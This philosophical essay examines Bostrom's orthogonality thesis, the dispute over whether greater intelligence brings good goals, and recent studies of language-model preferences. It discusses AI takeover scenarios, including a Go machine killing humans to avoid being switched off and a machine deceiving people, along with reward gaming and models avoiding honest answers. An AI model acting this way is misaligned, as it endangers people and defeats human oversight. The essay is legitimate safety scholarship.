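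In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind many of these hopes the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational agents with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They suspect that the rest of AI safety and ethics can do without the axiom, and explore what follows from rejecting it. Their work makes clear that agreement is a separate assumption and not part of what it means to be rational, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false.

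*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that greater intelligence may not lead even a single agent to unify its values. Evolved agents such as humans have many values, often inconsistent, and different situations activate different ones. According to the paper, this variety helps an intelligent agent cope with an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate it. If so, pressure towards coherence may be weaker than Smith supposed in 1994, and the lid-saver could reflect for years without giving up her odd desire. But a person can have a useful variety of values without wanting jar lids, so the argument gives her no particular reason to keep that desire.

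## What the dispute means for the orthogonality thesis

If the lid-saver could become far more intelligent and still want lids, other agents might combine great intelligence with goals that seem just as pointless. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning anything an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants to calculate the decimal places of pi forever.

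People who fear that AI could destroy humanity often rely on the orthogonality thesis. If great intelligence guaranteed good goals, they would have much less reason to worry about machines more intelligent than us.

### Bostrom's claim and its limits

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. The lid-saver is intelligent in this sense if she is good at finding lids, storing them cheaply and persuading her neighbours to give up theirs, whether or not lids are worth wanting.

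The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. He concludes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, and defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Goals involving paperclips or jar lids easily meet both conditions.

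Parfit thought that no fully rational person could be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Even if he was right, the orthogonality thesis can still be true, because it is about what a skilled planner could want. Bostrom takes no view on whether Parfit was right, and needs only the claim that a man with this indifference isn't necessarily unintelligent. Such a man could predict and plan flawlessly, and use these skills to make sure that his agony fell on a Tuesday.

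The dispute's bearing on the thesis depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and be moved by, but he thinks an agent could plan superbly while lacking some faculty needed to understand them. A rationalist might complain that he has protected the thesis by defining intelligence to exclude whatever would threaten it. The complaint has some merit, but Bostrom has a good reason for his definition. He wants to predict what machines will do, and a powerful planner with a crazy goal would be dangerous whether or not we called it rational.

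### If beliefs can motivate

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is worth doing, and that these beliefs would move it to act. The Humean theory of motivation rules this out, because it holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on a disputed theory, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

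1. The agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. The lid-saver might come to believe that she should help the poor, feel some inclination to do so, and still spend everything on lids.
2. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Someone could be brilliant at planning and never come to believe that anything is worth doing apart from its usefulness for getting lids.
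3. It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory of how beliefs motivate people would then not apply to it.

The suggestion about alien minds is the least helpful of the three. It supports the thesis only if we could build such a system to pursue any goal we liked, which is close to what Bostrom is trying to establish. The appeal to overriding desires is much better, because it lets a rationalist accept the thesis along with nearly everything Parfit said about reasons. To reject this appeal, one would have to hold that moral beliefs always override conflicting desires in a sufficiently intelligent agent. People sometimes knowingly do wrong, which suggests that, at least in humans, moral beliefs often fail to override those desires.

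### Arguments from how we could build a machine

Armstrong avoids the dispute over whether beliefs motivate by asking which goals a machine could have. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is about as good as possible at maximizing whatever reward signal we give it. In a thought experiment, an agent of this kind could design a machine for the real world that was as good as possible at achieving some goal. If the design would succeed, such a machine can exist, even though AIXI itself is impossible to compute.

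Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goals no such design could succeed. They would also have to accept that a society that badly wanted a machine with one of these goals would fail to build it, even with a million years and vast resources. This does seem hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips, though someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent can't want only paperclips will say the task is impossible however long the society works on it.

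Armstrong also points out that people already want many different things. If we can build machines as intelligent as people, we can presumably build one with any goal that some person has had, including those of saints, serial killers and foot fetishists. People pursue an even greater variety of things as means. With a gun to your head, you would fill in forms or push buttons in any order the gunman liked, without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a similar arrangement into one machine, with a simple part that rewards or punishes a clever part according to how well the clever part serves some goal. If the clever part were anything like a person, he expects that it would soon want the goal for its own sake. In much the same way, the lid-saver came to want lids for their own sake after the factory paid for them.

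One of his arguments concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to a machine of ordinary intelligence that wants paperclips. The ordinary machine could ask the Oracle what would result from each action open to it, then choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together the two would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could want paperclips has to explain why we couldn't build the Oracle or couldn't connect it. A critic could say that the Oracle would refuse to answer once it saw what its answers were for, but this assumes that anything able to predict so well must also care about the results.

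Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a simpler argument. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. Planning for paperclips is the same task whether we want them for the money or for themselves. This shows that an agent can use its intelligence to pursue the goal, but not that an intelligent agent would keep it. People who make paperclips for money have no reason to ask whether paperclips are worth wanting, but critics of the thesis think an agent who wanted them for their own sake might ask this and change its mind.

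### Possible agents and likely agents

Even if all these arguments succeed, they show only that highly intelligent agents with strange goals could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice. Armstrong likewise presents the thesis mainly as a warning to designers not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

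*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people wrongly move from this modest claim to much bolder ones. They may conclude that there is a substantial chance of AI with bad goals, or even that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Both samples are tiny, but the confusion is understandable because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated".

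We can accept that intelligent paperclip maximizers are possible and still doubt that anyone will ever build one. Most developers don't want to wipe out humanity, and the post suggests that good goals may be about as easy to produce as bad ones. It might also be impossible, or at least much harder, to model social behaviour without having a genuine sense of responsibility. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. If he is right, goals and intelligence are related in practice, but in a way that makes machines without human values more likely.

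The main philosophical views bear on these two questions differently.

| View | Are intelligent agents with almost any goal possible? | Are such agents likely to arise and keep their goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Humean theory of motivation | Supports the thesis, since no belief could give an agent a new goal by itself | Says nothing, since agents might still tend to want similar things |
| Humean view that no terminal desire is irrational | Removes one reason for doubt | Says nothing about which desires are common |
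| Parfit's view that some terminal desires are irrational | Leaves the thesis alone, since an irrational agent can be intelligent | Matters only if intelligent agents tend to notice and correct the fault |
| Coherence | Excludes few goals, since wanting only paperclips is perfectly coherent | May make isolated desires less common |
| Agency | Threatens the thesis only if nobody could act without the required ends | Matters if agents tend to acquire those ends |
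| Realism on which intelligence reveals what is worth wanting, and this always motivates | Contradicts the thesis | Makes bad goals unlikely in highly intelligent agents |

Arguments from agency could weaken the orthogonality thesis more than the table suggests if they correctly described agents' psychology. Armstrong mentions a researcher who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. But Gewirth's argument, like Korsgaard's about valuing humanity, concerns what agents are committed to and doesn't imply that they honor those commitments. The coherent Caligula can violate them and still plan and act.

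### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

The most direct case against the thesis is that an agent intelligent enough to discover deep truths about mathematics and physics would also discover that paperclips aren't worth wanting. We can imagine a brilliant agent who never discovers this, just as we can imagine a brilliant biologist who never accepts evolution, but we expect such biologists to be rare. This comparison suggests only that such agents are unlikely, not that they are impossible. It also assumes that there are facts about what is worth wanting and that the same kind of thinking can discover them. Chappell is a realist but denies the second assumption.

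In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why the usual predictions of catastrophe did not fully convince him. He says that anyone who really accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as means to moral improvement. He also finds it strange that a machine might master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use what it had learned to question its order to make paperclips. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

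Defenders of the thesis can agree that education often improves people. Most people already care about others to some extent, and learning more may show them what this concern requires. Someone without that concern might learn just as much and become no kinder. Armstrong observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to people who did real evil, such as Ted Kaczynski. His examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but they don't show that the two are unrelated in practice, which is the claim Aaronson was attacking. Aaronson has since moved towards the pessimists on the danger of AI. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommends the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and admits that he hadn't seen as far ahead as they did.

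Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis when "intelligence" means skill at achieving given goals. They object to how people use it in this argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

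Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have and superintelligent machines would have more of. People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise if it is about this kind of intelligence. If it is only about skill at achieving given goals, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses and the conclusion doesn't follow.

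Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary machine that plays Go. People who fear AI suppose that the machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to suppose that it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine that can think about its power supply couldn't also think about whether to play.

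Häggström replies that a superintelligent machine could consider any proposition that we can, but that considering a proposition isn't the same as accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the moon isn't. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping promises is always better than breaking them, and a very intelligent machine would see that.

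This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but only by letting the machine's goal determine what "better" means. Häggström expects a realist to object, so he considers the case where killing all humans is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. If the standard were the Ten Commandments, the machine could easily work out that killing everyone would break them more often, and carry on because its goal concerns only Go. Only Häggström's Tall Order, an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and will then act on, would guarantee that it stopped. If any part of the Tall Order is false, a highly intelligent agent could still have terrible goals.

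I think Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange. Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but they don't explain why reflection would give it a motive to change them. As they point out, people do sometimes change their goals after reflection, but people usually have many other concerns against which to judge a goal.

Even if the whole Tall Order held, we might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might require producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it might turn the matter in our bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. *Against Coercion* argues that if moral realism is true and a machine is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

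### Knowing what is right without caring

The requirement that moral knowledge motivate resembles moral internalism, which is different from Williams's internalism about reasons. According to a strong version of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung asks whether this view, together with moral realism, would refute the orthogonality thesis.

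Both views are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

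Dung argues that even strong internalism isn't reassuring. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give wise advice, but have no inclination at all to do what she says is right. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do these things. She may be using "ought" only to report what other people call right. Similarly, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgment, but their view doesn't imply that such a machine is impossible.

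A critic of the thesis could insist that a sufficiently intelligent machine would make genuine moral judgments and so be moved by them. But then intelligence would have to include a disposition to be moved in certain ways, and the critic would need to show that nothing could plan extremely well without that disposition. Dung thinks any successful objection must show this. Showing that intelligent agents would be good at ethics isn't enough, because the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning.

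Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence about psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence. If so, machines that developed general intelligence would usually develop moral abilities too, and it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Dung says the proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns how intelligence is likely to develop. The connection could still greatly reduce the danger if moral abilities normally came with moral concern.

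### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An intelligent agent may also give up its final goal without concluding that the goal was worthless. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe machines that can better achieve their present goals by changing them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it.

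In one of their examples, a machine wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward for it. To add numbers to the example, suppose her cooperation would bring the machine 10 paperclips and the reward would use up 3. Once Alice has cooperated, the machine will have more paperclips if it withholds the reward. She foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets nothing. But suppose it first changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. It will now prefer to give her the reward, because that uses up only 3. Alice cooperates, and the machine ends up with 7 paperclips. Changing its utility function to care about something besides paperclips has left it better off by its original standard.

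Such changes usually make sense only if the machine expects them to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and can let those others see at least part of its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would therefore have no reason to change. Among a few powerful rivals, it would probably make some changes, and more intelligent machines might make different ones. If thousands of equally powerful machines were competing to survive, the paper predicts that they would give up nearly all their original goals and end up with almost the same utility function.

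These cases, which the title describes as violations of the orthogonality thesis, contradict only a very strong form of it, on which any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. Miller and colleagues accept that more or less every combination could exist in some environment, which is enough for Bostrom's claim. The cases also don't support the rationalist. The machine in the example never discovers that paperclips aren't worth wanting, and a machine that wanted to help people might have to sacrifice its goal in the same way.

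### Whether values change as intelligence grows

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) argues that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same goals. Taylor mainly disputes the stronger form of the orthogonality thesis found on Arbital, which holds that building an intelligent agent to pursue a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

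One of Taylor's arguments concerns the concepts an agent uses to state its goals. An agent may begin with a simple picture of the world that includes paperclips, and later learn a physics in which nothing corresponds exactly to "paperclip". It then has to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. The lid-saver might face a small version of this problem if she learned that packaging engineers make thousands of closures, some of them part lid and part cork. Her old desire wouldn't determine what she should do about those, and any decision would slightly change what she wanted.

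Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a flood and would count the damage as a loss of 100 units, while another thinks the chance is 4 percent and would count the damage as a loss of 50. Each expects to lose 2 units on average, so each will pay up to 2 units for full insurance. In general, we can multiply the probability of certain situations by some number, divide the value of every outcome in those situations by the same number, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and predict exactly the same choices. Beliefs normally change as an agent learns, so if we can't distinguish its beliefs from its values, it is unclear what it would mean for the values alone to stay fixed.

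This argument seems weaker than the one about concepts. Two people who make the same choices today may respond differently to a new flood forecast, which would help us tell what each believes. But Taylor is right to doubt that every mind divides neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay the same, since human minds don't seem to. The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that if superintelligent machines needn't all end up with the same values, it is as important as ever to make sure their values are good. Taylor's view is consistent with this, since values can change with intelligence without getting better.

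*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that superintelligent paperclip maximizers are logically possible but doubts that many would survive. When agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals directly favour intelligence and keeping their options open should have an advantage. If so, the goals that become common will be neither paperclips nor human morality. This is a reasonable conjecture about which agents would last. But an agent that wants paperclips also has a reason to become more intelligent, so its disadvantage might be small.

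*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. These models learn from human writing, which contains people's values along with their knowledge. If we asked one to design a system to make as many paperclips as possible, it would look for plausible plans, and it would never think of using human flesh as raw material because that idea would be so alien to its training. The paper adds that no agent could work without values of this kind. An agent that judged every possible step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would have far too many steps to consider, even if it used every particle in the universe as a computer.

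The claim about language models may roughly describe how they usually behave, but the more general argument fails. An agent does need some way of ignoring most of its options. A Go program ignores nearly all possible sequences of moves because it has learned which ones tend to win, and it does this without any moral values. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn which plans tend to produce paperclips.

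Dung thinks current training methods give the thesis some support. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. The same methods can make a system excellent at earning many different rewards, including pointless ones. Systems trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If only some rewards could, that would limit which goals we could give a superintelligence by these methods, though other methods might still produce the rest.

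### What language models have shown so far

Some researchers think the behaviour of existing models already counts against the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares the decisions of models with those of machines in science fiction, and concludes that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that a model that was supposed to cure cancer as fast as possible refused when asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and gave the right moral reasons. These results make it harder to believe that a superintelligent machine would misunderstand such an instruction. They are weaker evidence about what it would want, because models learn from human writing and their developers train them to give acceptable answers.

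Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied what 20 language models choose instead of what they say. The models chose between tasks and had to carry out the ones they chose. They tended to avoid tedious work and to prefer tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write freely. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives did not explain many of these preferences.

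This is some evidence that capability doesn't simply remove odd preferences, at least over the range of models in the study. But Wang and colleagues measured which preferences the models had, not whether the models would give them up after thinking about where they came from. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) comes slightly closer to testing this. It found that two models favoured themselves in a test of associations, and that telling them to be neutral and unbiased had very little effect. However, telling a model to be neutral isn't the same as asking it to reflect, and an automatic association may not be a preference.

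In a better test, researchers would give a model an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for tasks with an odd number of words, and check that it affected the model's choices. They would then ask the model to consider whether the preference was worth having, without hinting at the answer, and see whether its choices changed. If most models dropped the preference, and more capable ones did so more often, we should expect fewer intelligent machines with pointless goals. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because it requires only that some possible agent would keep its goal after thinking it through.
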